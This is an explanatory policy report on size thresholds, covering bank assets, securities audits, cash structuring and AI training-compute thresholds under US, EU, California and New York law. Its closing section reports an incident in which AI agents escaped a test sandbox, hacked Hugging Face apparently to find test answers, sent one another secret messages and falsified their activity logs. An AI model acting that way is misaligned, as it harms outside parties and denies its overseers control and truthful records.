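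The Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (2026) covers the years 2016 to 2023. Before the threshold change, about 75 percent of the observations of banks with $40 billion to $60 billion in assets were below $50 billion. Some of that imbalance arose because smaller banks are more common. But the bunching faded after the change, and banks grew past $50 billion about twice as often. New bunching appeared below $100 billion, with a smaller amount below $250 billion.

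Few banks grew past $100 billion in either period. Four did so before the change and five after it, so the new threshold did not stop banks from growing. Pandemic deposits and inflation also increased bank assets in those years, which makes it harder to tell how many banks limited their growth to stay below the threshold.

### Companies near $75 million

Banks that cross the size thresholds face fee caps and capital requirements as well as reporting rules, so the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 is a better guide to how firms respond to reporting rules. Section 404 requires a company's managers to assess the internal controls behind its financial reports, and an outside auditor to check those controls.

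The SEC repeatedly postponed this requirement for companies with a public float below $75 million, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted them from the outside audit. Public float is the market value of shares not held by directors, managers or large shareholders. GAO, Congress's audit office, studied a non-representative sample of 96 companies and found that compliance cost those subject to the audit 19 percent more than exempt ones. Smaller companies paid more relative to their size.

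*Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach* (Dharmapala, 2023) uses public floats from company filings for 1993 to 2015. Dharmapala sorted them into $1 million bands from $50 million to $150 million and fitted a curve to the counts, leaving out the bands between $66 million and $83 million. He found no bunching before the Act. From 2003 to 2015, there were 1,272 annual observations between $66 million and $75 million, compared with 1,121 expected from the curve. The excess of 151 is about 13 percent of the expected number, or about 12 companies a year.

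Dharmapala also expresses the excess in dollars. The curve predicts about 125 observations in each $1 million band just below the threshold, so the 151 extra observations would fill 1.2 bands. An excess of this size would result if every company up to $1.2 million above the threshold had moved below it. Many companies ignored the threshold, so those that responded may have reduced their float by more than that.

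Nearly all the bunching occurred from 2003 to 2009, even though the exemption should have become more valuable once it was permanent. Compliance had probably become cheaper by then. *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2008) describes high start-up costs and a shortage of experienced auditors in the first years.

Dharmapala concludes that the results cast doubt on claims that the audit rules are very burdensome. He acknowledges that companies may have disliked the rules but found it expensive to keep their float down. Either way, few companies seem to have limited their float to avoid this rule about the reliability of reports.

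An earlier study by Iliev also found some bunching among 301 companies. Iliev wanted to compare companies just above and just below the threshold in 2004, but by then some had chosen which side to be on. The study therefore predicted each company's side from its 2002 float, which the company could not have adjusted in response to the rule. Gao and colleagues report Iliev's finding that audit fees doubled and shareholder value fell in the first year of compliance.

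### Real restraint and managed numbers

A company can stay under the $75 million threshold by growing less or by making its float look smaller on the day it is measured. Gao and colleagues looked for both in 6,946 annual observations of companies with a market value of $150 million or less. They compared companies below the threshold with companies above it, both before the Act and from 2003 to 2005.

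Companies already above the threshold had little to gain from shrinking slightly. Until December 2005, they could leave the stricter group only if their revenue and float were both below $25 million for two years in a row. Crossing was therefore nearly permanent for many companies, which gave those still below more reason to avoid it.

Some companies below the threshold held back their growth after the Act. Those with floats of at least $45 million reduced investment by 3.3 percent of total assets relative to smaller exempt companies. They were also 3.2 percentage points more likely to pay dividends or buy back shares, which takes money out of a company and so lowers its value. About 10 percent of companies in the sample made such payouts in a year.

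Other companies seem to have held down their float on the day the SEC's test measured it, the last business day of the second fiscal quarter. In that quarter, bad news made up a larger share of exempt companies' press releases, by about 29 percentage points after allowing for other differences, though this result rests on only 175 observations. Exempt companies were also about 5 percentage points less likely to report higher earnings in the second quarter, and their earnings then rose more than usual in the third.

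The companies above the threshold were adjusting to the new audits, which may explain part of the difference between the two groups. Comparing companies just below the threshold with those far below it gives better evidence, since both were exempt.

Companies could also lower their reported float more simply, without changing the company, by classifying more of their shares as belonging to insiders. Gao (2016) found in *To Comply or Not to Comply* that companies expecting higher audit costs tended to do this.

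How easily a firm can manage its measured size depends on how the rule defines size. The debit card cap uses a bank's assets at the end of the calendar year, which the bank could reduce by selling securities in late December. The stress test rules used an average over four quarters, so a bank had to hold fewer assets for much of the year to stay below the threshold. Alvero and colleagues got similar results with either measure, which suggests that year-end adjustments did not cause most of the bunching at $10 billion.

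Firms that actually limit their size can serve the purpose of a rule, which is why Goodhart welcomed the prospect of firms shrinking to avoid regulation. Liberty Street Economics suggests that size-based rules might usefully discourage growth among banks with much more than $10 billion in assets, and quotes the former Fed governor Jeremy Stein, who compared capital requirements that rise with size to a progressive tax. The benefit is harder to see when a small company turns down a good investment to avoid an audit. If a firm changes only the size it reports, the rule no longer covers it even though its risk is the same.

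### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups and their investors, campaigned to raise a threshold instead of staying below it. In 2015 its chief executive, Greg Becker, urged Congress to raise the $50 billion threshold, and the bank had just passed that size when Congress did so in 2018. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Enhanced Prudential Regulation of Large Banks* (2019), supporters of the change thought it would match each bank's requirements more closely to its risk, while opponents thought the extra risk would outweigh savings that went mainly to the banks.

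The bank's assets grew from $71 billion at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later, as start-ups deposited the money they had raised. Under the new rules, a bank with assets between $100 billion and $250 billion faced a Fed stress test only every two years and had lighter liquidity requirements. The Cleveland Fed notes that banks below $700 billion could also exclude unrealised gains and losses on some securities from their regulatory capital.

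Regulators placed banks in these categories by their average assets over four quarters. An average is harder to manipulate than a single day's figure, but it lags when a bank grows quickly. Because of this lag and the time banks were given to adjust, the Fed was not due to include Silicon Valley Bank in a stress test until 2024.

Silicon Valley Bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023 it announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales. The next day customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

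That April, the Federal Reserve published a review of its own supervision, led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. The review blamed the bank's managers for neglecting basic risks, and supervisors for being slow to recognise the problems and to force the bank to fix them. Barr also concluded that the lighter rules, together with pressure for less assertive supervision, had contributed. Randal Quarles, who held Barr's post when the Fed eased the rules, rejected that conclusion.

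Critics of the review argue that bad management and weak supervision are enough to explain the failure. They are probably right that an earlier stress test would have done little, because the Fed's scenarios at the time assumed that interest rates would fall in a recession. The older, stricter liquidity requirement might have helped more. The review estimated that the bank would have fallen short of it by the end of 2022, which might have forced the bank to act some months sooner. But no liquidity rule requires a bank to hold enough cash to cover losing a quarter of its deposits in a day.

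Supervisors and investors could already see most of the bank's risks, so missing reports were not the main problem. The bank's published accounts for 2022 showed about $15 billion of unrealised losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity, nearly as much as its equity of about $16 billion. Supervisors had also sent the bank many warnings that remained unresolved. The higher threshold reduced what the bank had to do about its risks.

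### Cash reports at $10,000

A bank may legally keep its assets at $9.9 billion for any reason, including to avoid a regulatory threshold. American law is stricter about cash. Banks must report to the Treasury when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day, and since 1986 it has been a crime to arrange transactions to avoid the report. Structuring means dividing one transaction into smaller ones so that none reaches a reporting threshold. For example, a customer with $27,000 in cash is structuring if they deposit $9,000 on each of three days to avoid the report, even if the money was legally obtained and they owe no tax on it.

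The law depends on intent because the deposits themselves are ordinary. A restaurant that takes in $9,000 a day might make the same three deposits. Without a test of intent, the law would either criminalize the restaurant owner's deposits or permit the other customer's.

Bunching can be a sign that some people are avoiding a threshold, but it can't identify them. If a bank expects 25 deposits just below $10,000 in a month and receives 40, some customers are probably structuring, which means keeping transactions small to avoid a report. Prosecutors need evidence about a particular person, and a change in behaviour after that person learns of the rule is especially useful. Dennis Hastert, a former Speaker of the House of Representatives, withdrew $50,000 at a time until bank staff questioned him. He then switched to withdrawals of less than $10,000, and pleaded guilty to structuring in 2015.

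How much a defendant has to know has been disputed. Waldemar Ratzlaf tried to pay a casino $100,000 in cash, learned that the payment would be reported, and went from bank to bank buying cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each. In 1994 the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because prosecutors had not shown that he knew structuring was illegal. Congress changed the law the same year, so prosecutors now have to prove that the defendant knew about the reporting requirement and meant to evade it, but not that the defendant knew evasion was a crime.

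Mistakes are still possible, particularly when the government seizes money before proving anything in court. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax found that most of the structuring seizures it sampled involved money from legal sources. Congress limited such seizures by the Internal Revenue Service in 2019.

Some rules combine divided amounts regardless of intent. A bank must add together the cash transactions it knows one customer has made in a day, so three $9,000 deposits on the same afternoon still lead to a report. The Dodd-Frank thresholds apply to the total assets of a banking group, so a $12 billion bank gains nothing by splitting into two $6 billion subsidiaries. These rules cover only the transactions or companies that they require someone to combine. The crime of structuring covers customers who spread their cash over several days, or over banks that cannot see one another's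 records, to avoid a report.

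## AI laws that begin at a training-compute threshold

American bank law sets its size thresholds in dollars, which a bank can read off its accounts. Several AI laws instead use a compute threshold, a level of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, and a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins. But developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. This saves them money whether or not a law applies, so a capable model can fall below a threshold without anyone trying to avoid it.

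### Estimating training compute

A language model contains a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In training, a computer feeds it text in small pieces called tokens, each a short word or part of one. For every token, the computer makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, and then works out how to adjust the parameters, which takes about four more. That makes six, the figure that Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, use for the most common type of language model. The standard estimate of training compute, C, is therefore:

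C = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the European Union's threshold of 10^25. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on the same text takes 1.8 × 10^25, which is above it. With 15 trillion tokens, a model crosses the threshold at about 111 billion parameters. The smaller model would also cross it if its developer trained it on more than about 24 trillion tokens.

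A developer can also estimate training compute from its hardware. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100 chip running at top speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, 10^25 operations would take about 5,300 chips ten weeks. Real training runs need more chips or more time, because chips rarely reach top speed. BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* reports that European guidelines accept either method.

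Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* cites a rough estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, that 10^25 operations would cost $7 million to $10 million and 10^26 would cost $70 million to $100 million. Those were prices in about 2024, and computation has been getting cheaper.

### What each law requires

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, set its main threshold at 10^26 operations. A company that was training a model above that threshold, or planned to, had to notify the federal government, describe how it protected the model's weights (the trained parameters), and share the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model behave dangerously. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The order also required reports on very large computing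 clusters.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The first model above 10^26 in the data behind Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. Epoch AI is a research group that tracks AI development. If its estimates are right, no company released a model above the main threshold while the order was in force, though the order could still have produced reports on planned training runs.

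The EU AI Act combines a lower threshold with heavier duties. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks once its model reaches 10^25 operations or is expected to. The notice must give the compute estimate and the method behind it. The company must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

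These duties began on 2 August 2025. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains that the European Commission gained full enforcement powers a year later, including fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets the rules. They are not binding, but Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* notes that the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The guidelines also use a training-compute threshold of 10^23 operations, above which the Commission treats a model that can generate language as "general-purpose". Providers of such models have lighter duties, including some on copyright.

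California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a report when they release such a model, and must normally tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The largest developers, defined by revenue, must also publish a safety framework.

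New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025 and the legislature later amended, closely follows California's law but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Law | Compute threshold | Main reports | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26; 10^23 for mainly biological data | Training plans, security measures and red-team results, to the federal government | Revoked January 2025 |
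| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notice of the model and serious incidents, to the Commission | In force; full enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Public report on each new model; incidents to a state office | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Similar to California's, with faster incident reports | Takes effect January 2027 |

### Fixed lines and presumptions

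California's law includes the compute threshold in its definition of a frontier model. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is outside that definition however capable it is, and state agencies can't expand the definition to include it. The state's Department of Technology can only recommend a new definition to the legislature.

EU law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that companies may contest the presumption. Under Article 51 of the AI Act (reproduced by activeMind.legal), the Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if the model's capabilities or impact match those of models above it. The Commission can do this on its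 own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

This power makes the European threshold much harder to exploit than a fixed one, but it works only if officials find out that a model with an unremarkable compute figure is unusually capable. That should be easy for a popular public model, because outsiders will test it within days.

The European Commission must also change the threshold when necessary to keep up with technology, according to the official text on its *Article 51* page. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one. The figure of 10^25 dates from 2023, and tens of models were about to pass it.

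### How many models are above each line

By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly known models that it estimated were trained with at least 10^25 operations. It listed another 22 that were probably below that threshold but might have reached it. On its estimates, only two of the 33 had passed 10^26: Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. It labelled the Claude figure "speculative".

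Many developers do not publish their training compute, so Epoch AI could make high-precision estimates for only nine of the 33. For many of the others, it inferred compute from the model's scores on standard tests. When it tried this method on models whose compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Meta's Llama-3 70B used about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, but its test scores implied 2.0 × 10^25, which wrongly put it above the EU threshold. Without the developer's figures, outsiders often can't tell whether a model near the threshold exceeds it.

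In May 2025, Epoch AI also forecast how many notable models would pass 10^26. It considered three scenarios, which differ mainly in how much companies invest and how many of them keep up with the leaders.

| Notable models above 10^26 | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the start of 2027 | About 10 | About 30 | About 80 |
| By 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

In the median scenario, the compute used in the largest training run grows by a factor of 4.6 each year. A developer that keeps pace would go from 2 × 10^25 to 10^26 in about a year. The forecast counts each new training run once, however many versions the developer makes from it, and leaves out models that never become public. A regulator that counted every version separately would have many more models to deal with.

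A rule designed for a handful of companies would cover hundreds of models by 2030, and Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to oversee that many models or raise the threshold.

### Why a capable model may fall below

Better training methods and better data reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability. For example, a developer that removes duplicate and low-quality text can train on fewer tokens. If such improvements halved the compute needed every year, a level of capability that took 10^25 operations to reach in 2023 would take 1.25 × 10^24 in 2026, an eighth of the EU threshold.

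Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, gives evidence of this trend from a public leaderboard, where the best score among models with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39 percent to 77 percent in two years. She also lists small models that beat much larger ones, such as Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, which outperformed BLOOM, with 176 billion.

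Such comparisons are only partly relevant, because the laws set their thresholds in operations, not parameters. By the formula, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens needs 7.2 × 10^23 operations, as much as a 176-billion-parameter model trained on about 680 billion tokens. Some of the small models on the leaderboard may have done well because their developers trained them for longer. Hooker's broader claim that training has become more efficient is still right, and Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, agree.

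A developer can also use distillation, which means training a small model (the student) on the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). The student can become nearly as capable as the teacher with far less training of its own. Harned points out that a company might keep a teacher above the 10^25 threshold off the European market and sell only a student below it, though the Commission could still classify the student based on its capabilities.

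More computation during use can also improve a model's answers. The model might write out a long chain of reasoning first, or produce many answers so that software can choose the best. It can also search documents that were not in its training data. None of this adds to training compute. Hooker cites an estimate that techniques applied after the main training run can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. On that estimate, the 70-billion-parameter model in the example could perform like one trained with 3.2 × 10^25 to 1.3 × 10^26 operations. The gains vary widely by task, so the multiple is only a rough guide to what a particular model could do.

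Several models can also work together. Harned describes a system of six openly available models that beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on one test, although each was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. It is unclear whether a regulator should add up their training compute or treat each model separately.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, shows that a leading developer's training compute can fall from one major model to the next. Earlier generations of GPT had each used roughly 100 times more compute than the one before. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year, yet performed better on many useful tasks.

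In pre-training, an AI model learns from a huge body of text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions or solve problems. Until recently, pre-training typically used 100 times more compute than post-training. From about September 2024, new methods for training models to reason made extra post-training much more valuable. Epoch AI estimates that developers using these methods could match a model's earlier performance with about a tenth of the pre-training.

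In its hypothetical example, a developer might once have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. With the new methods, $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could give the same overall performance, which would cut the total from $202 million to $22 million.

OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments, data and time. It used a smaller model because it faced pressure from competitors, especially in coding. These reasons are commercial, and Epoch AI doesn't mention a legal threshold. The example therefore belongs with growth that happens to fall outside a rule, even though training compute, the quantity the rule measures, fell in this case.

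The evidence is indirect, since OpenAI has not published either figure, and Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-4.5 are hard to reconcile. Its list of models puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, below the American thresholds. A note in the GPT-5 article puts GPT-4.5's cost slightly below the roughly $500 million that xAI spent on training Grok 4, which would buy several times 10^26 at Clark's prices. Public information therefore does not show whether GPT-5 was above 10^26, though it was very probably above the EU's line.

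Epoch AI expected the fall to be temporary because post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon make up a large part of the total. Developers would then need more compute overall. About a year before GPT-6 came out, Epoch AI predicted that it would use more compute than GPT-4.5.

### Which computation counts

The estimate for GPT-5 covers only the final training run. Developers also run many experiments and abandon some versions. OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so the total compute used to develop GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5. Whether compute rose or fell between the two models therefore depends on whether a rule counts only the final run or also the work leading up to it.

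Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, want rules that leave developers little room to choose a counting method that favors them. They would count all the computation a developer uses on a model, including experiments and abandoned versions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, recommends leaving abandoned versions out. Casper and colleagues also want separate thresholds for compute and cost, because a project can be low in one and high in the other. For example, data written by people is expensive but takes no computation, and the reverse is true of machine-generated data.

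Two exemptions from counting training compute have been proposed. The first would let a developer leave out the compute that others used to produce free, openly available models and data, partly because the developer often can't find out how much they used. It would still have to count the compute behind anything it had recently released itself, perhaps within the previous six months, so that it could not publish a half-finished model and restart the count from zero. The second would let a developer leave out work done only to reduce risks to society, such as filtering child abuse material from training data, because counting this work would discourage it.

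The safety exemption is hard to apply because training that makes a model more reliable may also make it more useful. Casper and colleagues would therefore require an itemised report that auditors can check, with a justification for each exemption. Developers could use reasonable estimates where exact figures are unavailable. Regulators would revise the thresholds and counting standards as often as every three or six months.

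The rule for counting compute can matter a lot in distillation, where a student model trains on a teacher model's output. Suppose a teacher model with 405 billion parameters took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train and then generates 1 trillion tokens of text. Generating the text takes only about two operations per parameter per token, or 8.1 × 10^23 in total. A student model with 70 billion parameters then trains on this text and 14 trillion ordinary tokens.

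| What the rule counts | Student's total | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| The student's own training | 6.3 × 10^24 | No |
| The same, plus writing the teacher's text | 7.1 × 10^24 | No |
| The same, plus training the teacher | 4.5 × 10^25 | Yes |

According to PPC Land, the European guidelines count fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and the generation of synthetic data toward training compute. In this example, adding synthetic data barely changes the total. Technology's Legal Edge reports that the original model's compute also counts when the Commission decides whether a distilled version is general-purpose, so a company cannot avoid the 10^23 threshold by shrinking its model.

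Under the proposal by Casper and colleagues, the count would depend on who trained the teacher. If the student's developer did, the total would be 4.5 × 10^25. If the developer downloaded someone else's open model, the teacher's training would not count, and an equally capable student would stay below the threshold. One reason to treat the two cases differently is that anyone could already use the open model, but doing so means the count does not measure capability alone.

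Casper and colleagues' main example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developer reported direct training costs of less than $6 million. DeepSeek used another of its models, R1, to help train V3, but left the cost of training R1 out of that figure. Casper and colleagues are right that the omission made V3 look cheaper than it was. But Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek built R1 by further training V3, so adding the two models' full costs would count V3's pre-training twice.

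Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pre-training compute, because developers and their customers fine-tune the same model many times and would have to recalculate after each change. In 2024, fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, so leaving it out changed the total little.

The argument for leaving out post-training compute because it is small is now weaker. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase the compute used for reasoning post-training tenfold every four months. If it started at 1 percent of pre-training compute and pre-training stayed the same, the two would be equal after eight months, and a rule that left out post-training would miss half the total. Growth at that rate could not last much longer than a year, but eight months would be enough. The EU's broader count now looks better, and California's law also includes later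 fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers.

The count is also ambiguous for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. For a model that has 400 billion parameters, uses 40 billion for each token and is trained on 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives 3.6 × 10^24 operations with the active parameters and 3.6 × 10^25 with all of them. The lower figure is closer to the number of operations the computer performs. Hooker wants the count to include the training of all the experts, because the model's performance depends on all of them, but found no guidance on this in the policies of 2024.

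### Has anyone stayed below on purpose?

There appears to be no documented case of an AI developer deliberately keeping a model below a legal compute threshold. This is weak evidence that none has done so, because the laws are recent, most developers keep their compute figures private, and a company that did this would have little reason to announce it.

The statistical test that economists use on banks would not work here yet. It needs many firms with accurately measured sizes, whereas Epoch AI's list had 33 models above the EU line and 22 uncertain ones. With an error of 2.2 times in either direction, a model that used 9 × 10^24 operations could be estimated at anywhere from about 4 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25. Errors that large would hide any bunching just below 10^25.

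A model just below the threshold is not suspicious in itself. Meta trained Llama-3 70B with fewer than 10^25 operations, but it also trained a 405-billion-parameter model in the same family with 3.8 × 10^25, which a company trying to avoid the threshold would be unlikely to do. Researchers have also considered whether companies might deliberately split a single training run to stay below the threshold. Seferis and Fist compare this to cash structuring and believe regulators could probably detect it.

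The 2023 order's rule for biological models was easier to avoid. It covered models trained "primarily" on biological sequence data, so Hooker noted that a developer could keep such data below half the total and face the general threshold, which was 1,000 times higher. She named two models that could work with biological sequences without being trained mainly on them. Neither is evidence of avoidance, and one, Galactica, came out before the order. Another model, xTrimoPGLM, had exceeded the biological threshold by a factor of six but, in her view, did not present a clearly greater risk than its predecessors. The threshold could therefore cover fairly harmless models while missing others with similar abilities.

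### The dispute over compute as a measure

Heim and Koessler make the main case for compute thresholds. A developer can estimate compute from its plans, at little expense, before training starts, so a regulator can learn about a model in time to prepare. A cloud provider can check the estimate against usage records without seeing the developer's code or data. Because large training runs are expensive, a high threshold exempts small companies and most universities.

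They accept that compute is a crude measure of capability and an even cruder one of risk. They would use it as a first filter, to decide which developers must notify the regulator and test their models. The test results, rather than the compute figure, would then generally determine which safeguards the developer needs. Tests measure danger more directly, but nobody can run them before the model exists, and the number of users is unknown until after release.

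Hooker thinks the thresholds are shortsighted and likely to fail. She points out that the governments that chose 10^25 and 10^26 never justified those numbers, and that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. Two models can have the same training compute even if only one has had safety training. A single threshold may also penalise models that serve many languages, because each extra language takes more compute.

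One proposal combines an index of several measures with a threshold that moves automatically to cover a set percentage of the models released each year. This would keep the number of covered models manageable as compute grows, but a developer could not be sure before training whether its model would rank high enough to be covered. A regulator could reduce this problem by setting each year's threshold from the previous year's models.

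Dean Ball objects on economic grounds in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*. Banks generally want to grow, so a rule based on size works against their incentives. Developers already want to use less compute because it is a cost, and a compute threshold gives them another reason to do so. Heim and Koessler reply to this kind of argument that cutting compute with today's methods makes a model worse, and therefore usually less risky. That holds for a developer's next model, which can't easily be trained with less compute without losing capability. Ball's objection holds over several years, as better methods will let developers reach the same capability with less compute than any fixed threshold.

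Ball also describes a dilemma for regulators. If they keep raising the threshold to follow the largest models, smaller developers will soon reach the same capabilities without being covered, but if they leave it alone, it will eventually cover much of the industry. The EU faces the same difficulty in updating its threshold, as the Act requires, because two of the reasons the Act gives for a change conflict. Algorithmic improvements allow the same capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold, while more efficient hardware brings more and smaller companies above it, which is a reason to raise it.

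The disagreement is narrower for reporting than for other duties. Ball would stop using compute to trigger regulation of models, but he accepts that reporting requirements could still start with the largest training runs. Heim and Koessler also see notification as one of the main uses of a threshold. If developers above the threshold only have to file a short report, covering a harmless model adds little burden, so a regulator can set the threshold low. The argument for a higher threshold is stronger where developers must also meet testing and security requirements, as in the EU.

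## AI activity and developers that compute thresholds miss

A developer can train a model far above a compute threshold and still be required to report little about it. Some duties begin only when the developer releases the model, and others only when the developer's revenue exceeds a set amount. Another firm that modifies the model may have no duties.

### Models in use before release

Internal deployment is a developer's use of an AI model inside its own organisation, before or without public release. Staff might use the model to write code, run experiments or test other models. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) expect that the models developers use internally will usually be more capable than those they sell, and will sometimes run with fewer safeguards.

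The main public report under California's SB 53 is due only when a developer deploys a model. The law's text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines deploying as making the model available to a third party, and excludes giving it to an outside firm mainly for testing or development. A developer could therefore use a model internally for a year without publishing anything about it.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must involve a model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying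 out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

The law requires these developers to publish how they assess internal use, but sets no minimum standard for the assessment. As Arnold and Llerena point out, a company that has to report only the assessments it makes has a reason to make fewer or less thorough ones.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, whatever their revenue and even if it happens during internal use. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. On the form, developers give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. Members of the public can also report incidents through the portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency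 in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, but from 2027 Cal OES must publish an annual summary without names.

New York's RAISE Act will require much the same. According to the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), incident reports must include the same four items, and large developers must submit summaries of their internal-use assessments.

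In the European Union, a developer must notify the Commission when a model reaches the compute threshold or is expected to, which can be well before release. But the AI Act regulates companies that put models on the EU market, so it is less clear how far the Act applies to a model that a company never releases.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off some of their usual safeguards and ran them in a computing environment that was supposed to have no internet access. AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to the test. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful model that OpenAI had not released.

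The sequence below draws on Arnold and Llerena, the San Francisco news site Mission Local, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| May | OpenAI detects irregular activity by its agents, as it later acknowledges |
| 9–13 July | The agents take about 17,600 actions that Hugging Face later reconstructs |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a breach by an autonomous AI agent |
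| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its own models were responsible |
| 10 August | A California official tells lawmakers that SB 53 did not require a report |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a fuller account |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |

Hugging Face found and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to OpenAI's own tests, according to the broadcaster KQED. The damage seems to have been small. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that appeared to be related to hacking tests.

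### Why the incident fell outside the reporting rule

Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident in SB 53 require actual harm: death or injury resulting from theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights; death or injury caused by a loss of control; and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face and the damage was nowhere near $1 billion, so none of the three applied. Under these definitions, someone could steal the weights of the most capable model in California without creating a reportable incident, as long as nobody was injured.

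The remaining kind requires no injury. The model must deceive its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought the agents had arguably deceived OpenAI, and that a test of hacking skill was arguably not designed to produce an attack on a real company. They doubted that the incident met the condition about catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same words, so the same doubt would apply under their laws.

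California's emergency office agreed that no report was due. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director, told the hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". In late August, according to Mission Local, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their own activity logs. This evidence makes deception much easier to establish, but it does not settle whether the incident showed a higher catastrophic risk. That is a judgement about future events, which is an odd thing to require before a company files a short form.

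A report would have added little in this case, because the state would have received only a few confidential lines, and Hugging Face and OpenAI voluntarily published far more. OpenAI did have to summarise any internal-use assessments it had made, but those summaries are also confidential.

A drawback of voluntary disclosure is that the company decides how much to disclose. OpenAI let METR and Redwood examine 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregularities in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded.

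California's lawsuit points to a larger reporting gap. The complaint says OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents but had told investigators of more than 80, according to IBTimes UK. Not all of the incidents were successful attacks, and the state has not yet proved any of its claims in court. If the figures are right, they are better evidence of a reporting gap than the Hugging Face break-in, which the victim would have disclosed whatever OpenAI did.

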